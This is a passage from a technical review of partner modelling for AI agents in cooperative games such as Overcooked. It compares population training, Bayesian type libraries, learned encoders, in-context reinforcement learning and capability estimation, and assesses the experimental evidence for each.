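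Suppose type A takes some telltale action 80 percent of the time and type B takes it 20 percent of the time. One observation then moves the posterior to 0.8 for one type or the other, which is enough to justify specialising. An agent that watches once and then picks the likelier specialist earns 8.4 on average, compared with 7 for the permanent generalist. (An agent that already knew the type would earn 10. *ConventionPlay* (2026) attributes this kind of shortfall to the cost of working out a partner's strategy during play.)

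The prior matters here too. If nine in ten training partners were type A, one observation pointing to B would still leave a 69 percent chance that the partner is type A, so the agent should keep treating it as type A. A second such observation would raise the probability of B to 64 percent, just enough to justify switching.

Training is difficult because the agent has to learn two things, neither of which raises its average on its own. If it specialises without using what it has seen, its average falls from 7 to 6. If it remembers what it has seen but still plays as a generalist, its average stays at 7. It gains only when it uses what it remembers to choose how to specialise, and even then it guesses wrong one time in five and earns 2. A learning method that follows small improvements in a noisy score can easily stay with the generalist strategy. Ni and colleagues call the fixed generalist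 an easy-to-learn local optimum, and in a simple signalling game they found that a single agent adapted less well to new partners as its training pool grew.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested agents in a treasure hunt where two players collect coloured coins and take them to the bank of the same colour. Two of the three kinds of partner always prefer one particular colour and the third alternates, so an agent does best by working out which colour its partner will go for and collecting the others. An agent trained to play one policy that was good on average scored 1.3. A network with an ordinary memory, trained only on the score, reached 7.7. Agents that also learned to predict the partner's future actions, and based their choices on that prediction, scored about 10.

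A simple classifier could partly identify the partner's type from the ordinary network's memory, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the network had some of the information it needed but may not have learned to use it, although its large lead over the average policy means its memory was probably useful for something. In a much simpler game with only two actions, the same kind of network learned the best strategy quickly. The researchers expect it to have trouble when the reward gives little information about the partner's type, as in the treasure hunt, where the agent earns the same for a coin whichever partner it has.

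Training also needs to require agents to infer who they are playing. Weis and colleagues trained agents that learned to identify their opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents played half of their training games against randomly generated strategies and half against other learning agents, without being told which was which. When the researchers either removed the random strategies or told the agents who they were playing, the agents ended up refusing to cooperate with each other.

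Inference during the game left agents open to exploitation when players' interests conflicted. A new agent trained only against one of these adaptive agents learned to push it into an unfair bargain. Cooperation emerged only when two such exploiters met and each pushed the other. The result doesn't carry over directly to a kitchen with a shared score, where partners have no reason to exploit each other, but it shows that an agent with an implicit partner model can be easier to steer.

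### Agents that learned their partners' speeds

The most direct evidence from a cooperative task comes from Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They divided the work in Overcooked into two jobs, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Each partner had its own speed at each job, set by how many steps it waited between actions. In training, the waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps. In testing, they were 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10, in combinations the agent had not encountered.

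The agent's network had a memory but no component for modelling partners, and its training did not reward it for predicting them. Unusually, the agent could choose at any step which of the two jobs its partner should do. If it had learned that its partner was quick at serving and slow at cooking, it could therefore use that information immediately.

Across five small kitchens, the agent with a memory that had trained with varied partners outscored one with no memory and one that had trained with a single partner. It also gave partners more time on the job they were faster at. Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a partner's speed from the numbers in the network's memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of a game. Their accuracy rose as the agent spent time with its partner, and it rose most for the agent that had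 trained with varied partners.

In a harder test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step game. The first partner was fast at cooking and slow at serving, and the second was the reverse. Soup production rose, fell at the switch, then rose again as the agent went from having its partner mostly cook to having the new one mostly serve. The agent had encountered such switches in training, but only in half of the games and at unpredictable times, so it could not have learned when to expect them.

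In another experiment, the agent could not see the kitchen and sensed only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. Its partners prepared ingredients, and their behaviour ranged from almost perfect to completely random. With new partners, agents trained on the full range of partners made an average of 9.43 soups per game. Agents trained with a single partner made 5.8, and agents without memory made 1.08.

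The last figure is weak evidence about partner models, because an agent that can neither see the pot nor remember filling it will struggle with any partner. The comparison between 9.43 and 5.8 is more useful, since both agents had memories and only their training partners differed. It shows that training with varied partners helped the agent cope with partners it could not see, but not whether the agent estimated how competent they were or learned a routine that works despite mistakes.

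The condition in the paper's title, "only when it matters", comes from a further comparison. One set of agents trained with the same varied partners but could not choose their partner's job. The probes recovered much less about partners' speeds from these agents' memories, less even than from the memories of agents trained with only one partner. Besides meeting many kinds of partner, an agent therefore also needed to make a decision that depended on how they differed.

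An agent that controls its partner's job has to keep track of its own decisions, which depend on the partner's speeds. In this comparison, a probe may therefore partly be detecting the order "serve" rather than an estimate of how fast the partner serves. Mikulik and colleagues also suspect that even an untrained network can retain its whole history in a form a decoder can read, which may explain why the probes found something in every agent. The changes in behaviour, especially the recovery after the switch, are better evidence that the trained agent used what it knew about its partner.

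Mon-Williams and colleagues also found that when they made the agent work faster, it learned to ignore its partner's abilities. The specialist example suggests why. If the generalist scored 9 points instead of 7, specialising would be better only once the posterior passed 0.875. A single telltale observation would no longer be enough, and an agent that waited for two would gain only about 0.4 points over the generalist. Similarly, if a fast cook can do most of the work alone, knowing more about the partner would barely improve the result.

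An agent can't assign jobs to an ordinary kitchen partner, whether a person or a program. It can choose only its own job, and an experiment with that restriction produced the weakest partner models. The study also had no human participants and covered only differences in ability, which are simpler than differences in beliefs or goals. The researchers trained five versions of each agent per kitchen and kept the best one, so a typical training run may do worse.

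### More varied partners, worse coordination

If inference requires partners who differ, a designer might make them as different as possible. Researchers, most of them at the University of Southern California, did this in Overcooked with quality diversity, a search method that looks for good solutions of many kinds. They divided the possible behaviours into 1,000 cells, according to how often players picked up onions, picked up plates and put ingredients in a pot. The search tried to fill each cell with the highest-scoring team that behaved that way.

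They then trained agents with memory on this population and on populations from four earlier methods, in six kitchens, and tested the agents with unfamiliar partners. To estimate how much an agent relied on a model of its partner, they used a swap test. The agent played the first half of a game with one training partner and the second half with another. If it had adapted to the first partner, it should score lower than if it had kept the same partner throughout.

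| Training population | Variety of skill | Variety of jobs done | Points lost in swap test | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 14.3 | 8.6 | 32.8 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 17.0 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.4 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 0.38 |
| Quality diversity | 4.8 | 10.3 | −8.6 | 0.24 |

The population with the widest variety of jobs produced the worst teammate by a large margin. That agent scored slightly higher when its partner changed, which suggests that it had learned one policy for everybody. The researchers ranked the populations on each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by final score. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that they are reversed. The correlation was −0.4 for variety of jobs, 0.3 for variety of skill and 0.7 for the swap test. They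 conclude that a population is useful if it makes it easy for the agent to learn to model its partners, and that behavioural variety alone is a poor guide to usefulness.

Five populations are too few to establish this. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.7 or more would still occur about 12 percent of the time. Without the quality-diversity population, the correlation for the swap test falls to 0.4. Of the remaining four, the one with the greatest variety of jobs has the best score, so the case against variety depends entirely on the quality-diversity population.

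The partners in that population also varied far less in skill than those in the others, because the search kept only the best team it found for each style of play. Fictitious Co-Play had already shown how much an agent gains from training with unskilled partners, so their absence could explain much of the poor result. The search also started from one trained agent and changed only the last layer of its network, so all the partners shared every other layer. Hidden-Utility Self-Play may have had an advantage, because it makes its training partners in much the same way as the benchmark made its test partners, by giving them random rewards for different jobs.

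The swap test is also ambiguous. When a new partner enters a kitchen that somebody else has arranged, the agent may lose points because the situation is unfamiliar. An agent that models its partners well and quickly notices when one has been replaced would lose few points, so it would look as if it had no model. The agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained to expect switches were partly like this. A large loss is therefore a sign that the agent had adapted to its first partner, but a small loss could mean either that it never adapted or that it adapted to both partners.

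By contrast, Teiletche and colleagues found with PopGen that training with more distinct partners raised an agent's lowest scores. Their partners differed in overall strategy, which the researchers judged from written descriptions, whereas the quality-diversity search distinguished partners by counting events. A team that picks up four onions and a team that picks up five fall into different cells in that search but may need the same response. Partners who differ in ways that don't change the best response make training harder without giving the agent any reason to tell them apart.

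PopGen's agent also changed its role to suit its partner, putting in onions with one and serving with another. This may not require any inference about the partner. An agent that puts onions in an empty pot and collects soup from a full one will take over whatever job its partner neglects. It can do this from the current state of the kitchen, without remembering what its partner did earlier.

### What the original kitchens test

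Gessler and colleagues argue that the standard Overcooked kitchens rarely require more than this. Both cooks see everything, so each can work out every good joint plan from the current state without remembering the past. They fail to coordinate only if they choose plans that clash immediately. With a fixed starting position and no randomness, the cooks could even succeed by each memorising a sequence of moves.

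They illustrate the difference with a guessing game. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The second player, Bob, sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Whichever button Alice presses, odd-numbered bulbs always mean one animal and even-numbered bulbs the other, so Bob could be right every time with any Alice. But when the researchers trained ten pairs separately, each Bob did well with his own Alice and badly with others, because he had learned the meaning of only the bulbs she lit. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random guessed perfectly with every Alice.

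The same plan is best with every type of partner in this game, so the posterior has no effect on what Bob should do. He needs experience with all the bulbs, but not a partner model. Most of the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens seems to come from a similar lack of experience, which is why varied starting situations closed so much of it. Mon-Williams and colleagues had to add unequal speeds and control over the partner's job before inference was clearly worthwhile.

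Some hidden-recipe kitchens in OvercookedV2 require inference. In two of them, both cooks learn after each delivery whether it was correct. The cook who knows the recipe can signal, for example by putting an ingredient on a particular counter, but no signal has an agreed meaning. The pair must settle on a code during the game, using correct and incorrect deliveries as feedback, and no fixed policy can do this with every partner.

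Agents trained with populations of partners did badly there. In the simpler of the two kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play agents from separate training runs scored 6 when paired with each other. Chirra and colleagues later tested two other population methods, MEP and GAMMA, whose agents scored 4 and 7. Self-play agents scored 145 with copies of themselves and minus 81 with others.

The Fictitious Co-Play agents scored only 35 with copies of themselves, and the MEP and GAMMA agents scored less than 10. They had barely learned to do the task with any partner, so their failure with strangers is weak evidence that population training can't produce a partner model when one is needed. Gessler and colleagues also point out that their Fictitious Co-Play population was fairly small and that a larger one might have helped.

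Researchers concluded in 2025 that these kitchens would require new algorithms able to adapt during a game. Programs that language models wrote for Chirra and colleagues have since succeeded without a new algorithm. In one of these kitchens, separately written programs from Claude Fable 5.1 scored 172 together, almost as much as each scored with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues read the code and found programs that signal which convention they will use, detect when a partner departs from it, and change their behaviour to establish a new one. These programs therefore contain a partner model that a person can read.

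The setup supplied no training partners, and the language models could not test their programs with those from other runs. They did have the information that the final test would involve unfamiliar partners, and their general knowledge may have led them to similar ideas about what signal would be sensible. Claude Fable 5.1's working notes show that it introduced some variety by writing alternative partners and testing its program with them.

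## Combining explicit inference with artificial partners

Training with a varied population can produce a partner model, but not reliably. A designer can instead build the inference into the agent and use artificial partners to supply the possibilities it chooses between. AssistanceZero did something similar for goals. The idea of doing this for partners' habits comes from research on ad hoc teamwork, which studies how an agent can join teammates it has never practised with.

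### A library of partner types

The agent starts with a list of types. Each type is a complete program for how a partner might behave and gives a probability for every action the partner could take next. A designer can write the types by hand or learn them from recordings of earlier partners. During the game, the agent updates the types' probabilities by Bayes' rule and plans its own moves, giving more weight to the more probable types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) call their version HBA in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*.

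If the partner's true type is on the list, the agent can find it quickly. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, gave HBA ten types in simple games with two actions per player. HBA often identified the other player's type within three to five rounds, and usually in fewer than 20. The starting probabilities still affected its long-term results, because they influenced its first moves, which changed how an adaptive opponent treated it.

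Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested HBA with visitors to a public science exhibition, where 186 people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and 241 played rock-paper-scissors, for 20 rounds per game. The researchers guessed that people would switch between a few simple habits, and wrote a type for each. In rock-paper-scissors, HBA won significantly more often than a program that only learned how often people chose each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, HBA earned about as much as a similar rival program, but HBA and its human partner together earned significantly more than the rival and its partner. These results are evidence that a short list of types can work with people, but the games offer only two or three actions, and a list that covers most of what people do in them would cover far less of what they do in a kitchen.

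### When the true type is missing

Albrecht and colleagues show that an incomplete list of partner types can keep an agent from ever succeeding. Suppose a partner goes left, right, left, right, and the agent has to go the same way at the same time. If the only type on the agent's list goes right, left, right, left, the agent will choose the wrong direction every time and keep expecting to succeed on the next attempt. But an incorrect list can also be good enough. Suppose it contains one type that always goes right and another that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict that the partner will go right on the second move, so the agent succeeds then.

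The agent cannot tell from the posterior which of these situations it is in, because the posterior only compares the types with one another. The probabilities add up to 1 even if every type is wrong, so a type with a probability of 99 percent may just be the least bad. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a separate statistical test for each type. The agent generates actions that a partner of that type might have taken, then scores how well these actions and the partner's real actions fit the type's predictions. If a score like the partner's would be very unlikely under that type, the agent rejects the type and can then try others or fall back on a cautious default.

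Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA with an incomplete list in a game where three players collect food on a grid and some food takes several players to lift. The list had four simple rules, such as going to the nearest food, and assumed players could see the whole grid. The real teammates either followed these rules with limited sight or used one of two learning algorithms that were not on the list. Some also changed their behaviour during the game.

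Even so, HBA finished 83 percent of the games, compared with 73 to 75 percent for three programs that learned during play without a list. It also earned more than twice as much per time step in the games it finished. It often mistook a learning teammate for one that followed a simple rule, but this did little harm because the two behaved alike. Six people who played the same games finished all of them and did better than even a version of HBA that always had the correct types. The researchers attribute this partly to people's better planning.

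Strict use of Bayes' rule causes another problem when the true type is missing. If a type gives an action zero probability and the partner takes that action, the type's posterior drops to zero and can never recover. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, point out that this can eliminate a good model for one mistake while keeping a poor one that guesses almost at random. Their method, PLASTIC, uses a gentler update:

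$$P_{\text{new}}(m) \propto P(m)\,\bigl[\,1 - \eta\,(1 - P(a \mid m))\,\bigr]$$

Here m is a model of the teammate, a is the action it took, and η is at most 0.5. Suppose a good model assigns the teammate's action a probability of 90 percent nine times in a row, then assigns the tenth action zero. A poor model always assigns 25 percent. Under Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the good model reach about 100,000 to 1 after nine actions, then fall to zero. Under the gentler update with η = 0.5, they reach 43 to 1, then fall to 35 to 1 after the mistake. The gentler update tolerates mistakes better, but the agent takes longer to become confident.

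Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated robot soccer. Independent developers wrote these teams, and the researchers did nothing to make them resemble the teams in PLASTIC's library. PLASTIC still found similarities it could use to adapt quickly.

Planning ahead is difficult in soccer, so Barrett and Stone had introduced a version in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* that stores a ready-made policy for playing with each past team. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), it decides which past team the current one resembles by finding the most similar recorded situation for each past team and checking whether the game continued in the same way.

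The stored policies bring back the original problem, because each suits only teams like the one it was trained with. *CooT* (2025) compares this kind of library with a network that takes recent play as input and adjusts its actions directly. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the library scored 19.4 and the network 38.3. This is only one kitchen, and a library's score depends heavily on which policies it contains, but the result shows that calculating a posterior is of limited use if none of the stored policies suits the partner.

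### Specialists for groups of partners

Ni and colleagues build the library automatically from a trained population. For each kitchen, they train ten pairs of agents and give each agent random bonuses for events in the game, much as Hidden-Utility Self-Play does. They then measure how similar two pairs are by swapping their members:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2) + J(B_1,B_2)}$$

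A₁ and A₂ are the two members of pair A, and J is the score of the two agents in brackets. If both original pairs score 100 and the mixed pairs score 80 and 60, the similarity is 140/200, or 0.7. A clustering algorithm groups similar pairs and chooses the number of groups, which was three in one kitchen. Unlike the quality-diversity search, this method tends to group partners that work well with the same teammates, even when they behave differently.

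The researchers next train one specialist for each group, as a best response to that group's members. They also train networks to predict a partner's next sub-goal. They define 11 kinds of sub-goal, such as taking an onion from the pile or delivering soup, or 44 if particular pots and counters are counted separately. To label a recorded game, a program finds the next thing the partner picked up, put down or delivered, and treats that action as the partner's intention up to that point. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes partners never change their minds halfway or press the wrong button, although people do both.

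One prediction network learns from each group's games, and a general network learns from all of them. When the agent meets a new partner, every network reads the game so far and predicts the partner's next sub-goal. The agent then calculates how far each group's predictions are from the general network's:

$$D_i = \sum_{\tau \le t}\ \sum_{j}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(c^{\,i}_{\tau j}\ \|\ c^{\,\text{general}}_{\tau j}\bigr)$$

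Here c is the probability that a network assigns to sub-goal j at step τ, and D_KL is a standard measure of how much two probabilities differ. If the general network assigns a 0.8 probability to the partner fetching an onion, a group network that assigns 0.7 adds 0.03 to its total, while one that assigns 0.1 adds 1.15. The specialist for the group with the smallest total chooses the agent's next move. The agent repeats this at every step, except that it starts the game with a random specialist because it has no evidence yet.

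Although the sub-goals have names, the method is not Bayesian inference, because it has no prior over groups and never calculates how likely the partner's actual moves were under each group. It shares one weakness with a posterior, which is that some group always ranks first, here the one with the smallest total, even if the partner resembles none of them.

### Specialists compared with a single best response

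Ni and colleagues mainly compared choosing between specialists with using a single agent trained as a best response to all ten partners. They tested both in seven kitchens, first with the whole kitchen visible and then with a limited view. Choosing between specialists did at least as well as the single agent in six of the seven fully visible kitchens and in all seven with a limited view.

In Counter Circuit, the researchers also increased the training pool from 5 partners to 75. Both agents improved, but the one with specialists improved more, so the gap widened. The single agent still benefited from extra partners, whereas in the signalling game a larger pool had made it adapt less well. The researchers varied the pool this much in only one kitchen, so the gap may not widen elsewhere.

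Removing either the grouping or the selection lowered the score. The sub-goals mattered much less. Scores were similar when the researchers cut the list from 44 sub-goals to 11 or 6, and even when the networks predicted only the partner's next basic action, such as a step to the left, though the more detailed lists did slightly better. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having several specialists and a reasonable way to choose between them, and little of it from describing the partner in terms of intentions.

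A comparison with CBPR, a Bayesian method, tests more directly how to choose a specialist. CBPR also had a specialist for each group, but selected one by using Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the partner during the game. To judge the choices, Ni and colleagues measured how often each method took the same action as the ideal teammate, the agent that had originally trained with the test partner. CBPR matched that agent more often than their own method did, but their method had a higher average score, both with the whole kitchen visible and with a limited view.

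The two results are compatible because matching actions is an imperfect measure of teamwork. Many steps in a kitchen hardly affect the score, while a few, such as blocking a corridor, affect it a lot. An action that differs from the ideal teammate's may also work just as well. So the comparison favours Ni and colleagues' method for making soup, but it does not show that predicting intentions identifies a partner better than Bayes' rule does.

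The study also does not show how well the method would work with people, because all the test partners were artificial. The researchers had trained them in the same way as the partners in the library, with new random bonuses, so a suitable specialist was likely to be available. The test partners also did not learn during the game. Ni and colleagues found that the method generally did better when it used more of the game so far, but they note that a shorter memory would make it easier to follow a partner who changes strategy, as people often do.

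The method also does not infer beliefs. A cook with a limited view might carry a plate to a pot because they wrongly think the soup is ready. The networks could predict that the cook is about to collect soup, but they cannot represent the cook's mistake. The sub-goals are also a fixed list of kitchen actions, so a designer would have to write a new list for a different task.

### Learned partner encoders

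Another way to combine the approaches is to give the agent's network a separate part, called an encoder, that describes the partner. The designer decides to include this description, but training determines what it contains. The description is a list of unlabeled numbers, so an encoder falls between an explicit model and an ordinary network's memory.

Encoders differ in what they learn to describe. LIAM compresses the agent's experience into a short list of numbers from which another part of the network must reconstruct information about the partner. MeLIBA, which Zintgraf and colleagues tested in the treasure hunt, learns to predict the partner's future actions. According to Ni and colleagues, PECAN estimates a partner's rough skill level from previous games, so it needs some experience with a partner before it can help. PACE, which rewards the agent for identifying its partner, did worse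 than Cross-Environment Co-Play in the study with people, but the two methods differed in much more than the encoder.

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark released in September, provides a better-controlled comparison. It compares LIAM and MeLIBA with a plain agent that has a memory but no encoder. All three used the same basic network design, trained for the same number of steps and met the same partners, which came from either Fictitious Co-Play or CoMeDi. The researchers tuned each method separately for each task, trying up to 140 settings. The settings had a large effect on scores, so a poorly tuned rival could have made a new method look better than it was.

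The test partners included hand-written programs, trained agents and, in some tasks, models based on recordings of people. For each partner, the benchmark divides a team's score by the best known score with that partner, so that a weak partner does not make the agent look bad.

The encoders gave little or no benefit in two versions of the food-collecting game. In a small version of the card game Hanabi, both encoder agents did markedly worse than the plain agent, even though the game might seem ideal for a partner model because players see everyone's cards except their own and help one another with a limited number of hints. In Overcooked, however, MeLIBA did substantially better than the plain agent in both kitchens tested, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, whichever population it had trained with. LIAM beat the plain agent in Cramped Room.

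*JaxAHT* attributes the difference to roles. In Overcooked, one cook may need to fetch onions while the other serves, so the best response depends heavily on what the partner is doing. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that a plain agent's memory can hold enough information about its partner, and this may be true in the other tasks. If so, also training the network to describe the partner would add nothing useful and could interfere with learning to score.

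This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark does not test it separately. An encoder might also help because predicting a partner gives the network a clearer training signal than a noisy score does. Even self-play agents had little trouble with unfamiliar partners in Cramped Room, so a partner model did not seem necessary there. But the new benchmark's test partners included specialists in onions or plates, which make roles matter more. Researchers could separate the explanations by changing the encoder's output about the partner during a game and checking whether the agent changes its role.

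The benchmark also gives reason for caution about libraries of specialists. To estimate the best possible score with each test partner, the researchers trained a specialist agent with that partner alone. Some agents trained on whole populations scored higher with a partner than its specialist did. *JaxAHT* suggests that practice with other partners helped them learn, although the specialists had at most a third as much training. An agent that correctly identifies its partner can therefore still do worse by switching to the matching specialist if that specialist has not learned to play well.

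## How much data, interaction and computation each approach needs

Researchers often call a method sample-efficient if it learns from little data. In human-AI coordination, the term can refer to the use of at least five different resources, and a method that uses less of one often uses more of another.

Zhang and colleagues trained each Cross-Environment Co-Play agent for 3 billion steps of simulated practice, or about 12 million games, which took around a day on fast hardware. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) generated about 1.2 billion steps for *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*.

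Approaches that use recorded human play also need someone to collect new recordings for each new task. The amount can be small. For example, AssistanceZero's models of people used 18 recorded games.

An agent may also have to observe a new person for a while before it can adapt, and until then it is a poor partner. The method in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) takes about five tasks. The method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) makes predictions after about 20 steps.

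Computation during use matters because a person won't wait long for a robot to act. A trained network runs once per step. Bayesian Delegation needed roughly three hours on one processor core for a game of at most 100 steps, or nearly two minutes per step for the two cooks. CLIPS has to evaluate every goal on its list.

Finally, both approaches need knowledge that a designer builds in by hand. For Bayesian Delegation, Wang and colleagues wrote down what each kitchen action requires and changes, and a search program used this to work out the sub-tasks. For learned agents, a designer has to write the simulator and the scoring rule, and often some hints. For example, during the first third of training, Mon-Williams and colleagues gave their agent extra points for filling the pot and cooking.

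| Method | Simulated practice | Recorded behaviour | Observation of a new partner | Computation during use | Built in by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | 3 billion steps per agent | None | Part of a game | One network pass per step | Simulator, kitchen generator, score |
| Agent trained by Mon-Williams and colleagues | 15 million steps, plus training the partners | None | Part of a game | One network pass per step | Simulator, score, two jobs, range of speeds |
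| Algorithm Distillation | 1.2 billion steps | 150 million of those steps | No improvement in 100 games | One network pass per step | Simulator, score |
| Bayesian Delegation | None | None, but beta fitted to 45 people's judgements | From the first move | About three hours per game | Kitchen rules, planner |
| Capability estimation | None in a household, a pre-trained policy in a kitchen | None | About five tasks | 500 simulated plans after each task | Task model, score, list of abilities |
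| Behaviour as programs | None | None | About 20 steps | Writing 30 programs, then running them | Description of the setting, program outline |

A company can spread the cost of training over everyone who uses the robot, but each new user has to put up with the period of observation. The table doesn't include the text used to train the language model that writes the programs in the last row.

### Learning a partner's code

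A small signalling game illustrates how these requirements differ. In each round, a sender sees one of four letters, chosen at random, and sends a number from 1 to 4. The receiver guesses the letter, and then both players see the right answer. Each sender has a fixed code that pairs every letter with a different number, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible codes.

Suppose a designer trains a receiver with randomly chosen senders and wants it to meet every code. New codes are common at first, but when only one is missing, each sender has a one in 24 chance of using it. The average number of senders needed is

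$$24\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{24}\right)\approx 91$$

A Bayesian receiver that knows codes are one-to-one needs no training partners. It starts with all 24 codes equally likely and eliminates those that conflict with the answers. One pair leaves six codes, a second leaves two, and a third settles the matter. The first round always reveals a new pair. The next new pair then takes 4/3 rounds on average, because three of the four letters are still new, and the third takes two rounds:

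$$1+\frac{4}{3}+2\approx 4.3$$

If the designer had not told the receiver that codes are one-to-one, the receiver would have to see all four pairs with every new partner. That would take 8.3 rounds on average, four more than it takes with this information.

The figure of 91 counts training partners and the figure of 4.3 counts rounds with one new partner, so their ratio doesn't measure relative efficiency. A receiver that has practised with all 24 codes still needs 4.3 rounds on average to be certain which one a new sender uses, as the Bayesian receiver does. The approaches differ in how fast their requirements grow with the number of codes. With eight letters and eight numbers there are 40,320 codes. Meeting them all would take about 451,000 random senders, while the Bayesian receiver would need about 14 rounds with a new sender.

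However, a network with memory may not need to be trained on every code. It could learn to repeat the previous answer for the same number, and to avoid letters that already belong to another number. Training on a few codes might be enough for it to learn both. It would then make the same guesses as the Bayesian receiver, so it would have learned the same inference from examples rather than from a designer.

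The agent trained by Mon-Williams and colleagues gives this reply some support, since it adapted to new partner speeds after practising with 36 combinations. But speeds, unlike codes, have in-between values, so an agent can treat a partner who waits eight steps much like one who waits seven or nine.

Training on few codes can also teach the wrong rule. Suppose every training sender uses either the alphabetical code (A is 1, B is 2, C is 3 and D is 4) or one of its three rotations, such as A is 2, B is 3, C is 4 and D is 1. One answer then reveals the whole code. A network that learned this shortcut would do perfectly in training but draw false conclusions about senders who used any of the other 20 codes. The choice of partners therefore matters as well as the number, although Ni and colleagues got better results in one kitchen by raising their pool from 5 partners to 75.

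### Learning to adapt from recorded games

A network trained on a very large collection of games with varied partners might learn a general rule for adapting to anyone. In-context reinforcement learning is an attempt to train such a network. The network receives a long record of its recent games, including the scores, and is supposed to play better as the record grows, without any change to its weights. The method has worked in single-agent tasks.

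Jing and colleagues tested it with new teammates in OvercookedV2, using a recipe that changed after each correct delivery. They created 80 artificial teammates using four population methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. For each teammate, they trained agents from scratch and recorded the agents' progress from random to skilled play. They kept the 150 million steps that showed the clearest improvement.

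They trained three kinds of network on these recordings. Algorithm Distillation learns to predict the learning agent's next action, in the hope that the network will continue to improve as the agent did. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict what an expert would do, given a record of play with the same teammate. AMAGO learns to raise the score instead of copying actions. The test teammates were four kinds of hand-written program, ranging from ones that contributed almost nothing to ones that could make and deliver a dish alone. The table gives the average scores.

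| Agent | New teammates, familiar kitchens | New teammates, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The trained networks did about as well as an agent that acted at random, and in new kitchens they did worse. Their scores did not rise over 100 games with the same teammate. Larger networks helped only modestly, and showing the networks their teammate's actions had mixed effects. Longer records made little difference in most settings. Jing and colleagues conclude that the networks did not infer who they were playing with and instead played in a fixed, average way.

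In four of the six familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer both scored zero with the two weakest kinds of teammate, 10 to 12 with the next, and 40 with the most capable. The teammate was probably doing nearly all the work, so the networks may have learned little more than to keep out of the way. Their failure is clearer in one of the other two kitchens, where random actions scored zero with every kind of teammate but the two networks averaged minus 8 and minus 16, presumably because they helped to deliver wrong dishes.

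The benchmark shows that learning from a huge number of recorded steps does not guarantee adaptation. Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent learned to adapt from 15 million steps, about a tenth as many as the benchmark's networks learned from. But it learned by practising rather than from recordings, could choose its partner's job, and was tested with partners that differed from its training partners only in speed. The benchmark included no agent with an explicit partner model, so it can't show whether such an agent would have adapted better.

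### Estimating what a partner can do

Most agents discard what they have learned about a partner when the game ends, or can use it only in the same task. Tisnikar and colleagues designed CE-CM (Capability Estimation via Contextual Models) to learn which actions the partner can perform, information that still applies in the next task. For example, a person who cannot carry plates in one kitchen probably cannot carry them in another.

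The designer first writes a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as being able to pick things up in the bathroom. After each task, the program makes 500 guesses about which abilities the partner has. For each guess, it plans how the team would have done the task if the guess were right, and it keeps the guess if the plan closely resembles what the team did. If more than half of the guesses kept so far include an ability, the program counts it as one the partner has. This approximates Bayes' rule without calculating the probability of every action. The program then plans the next task, giving the partner only jobs that fit those abilities.

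In a simulated household with 20 abilities, which allow more than a million combinations, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. The simulated person could correct the robot whenever it chose an action that did not fit the person's plan. At first, about 75 percent of the robot's actions needed correcting. After five tasks, this fell below 30 percent with a highly capable person and below 5 percent with a less capable one.

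A cooking game with ten abilities was harder. After five tasks, the program was still wrong about nearly two of the ten on average. It gave its simulated partner fewer jobs that the partner could not do, including in new combinations of kitchen and recipe. But with two of the three types of partner, the number of corrections hardly changed. Many plans in this game are equally good, so knowing what a partner can do does not show which plan they will choose.

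Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 225 games in which 15 people, with some of their actions disabled, cooked with a fixed assistant. People rarely followed the plan the program predicted, so it rejected nearly all its guesses. It misidentified 46 to 75 percent of the abilities, while tossing a coin would get 50 percent wrong. A second version compared each game with up to 50 plans and kept a guess if any plan matched. This reduced the error rate to between 27 and 39 percent.

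That is a large improvement, but two of the three types of participant lacked only three of the ten abilities. An assistant that assumed these people could do everything would have been wrong about 30 percent of the abilities, while the improved program was wrong about 29 and 27 percent. By this count, the estimates were hardly better than having no model. The researchers also made them after the games, so the study doesn't show whether they would have helped anyone. CE-CM needs little data when its planner predicts the partner well, but its advantage over assuming that the partner can do everything nearly vanished with people.

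### Behaviour as short programs

Jha and colleagues do without a planner. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts. To predict what someone at a crossing will do, it may be enough to know that people wait for the green light and then go, without working out where they are heading.

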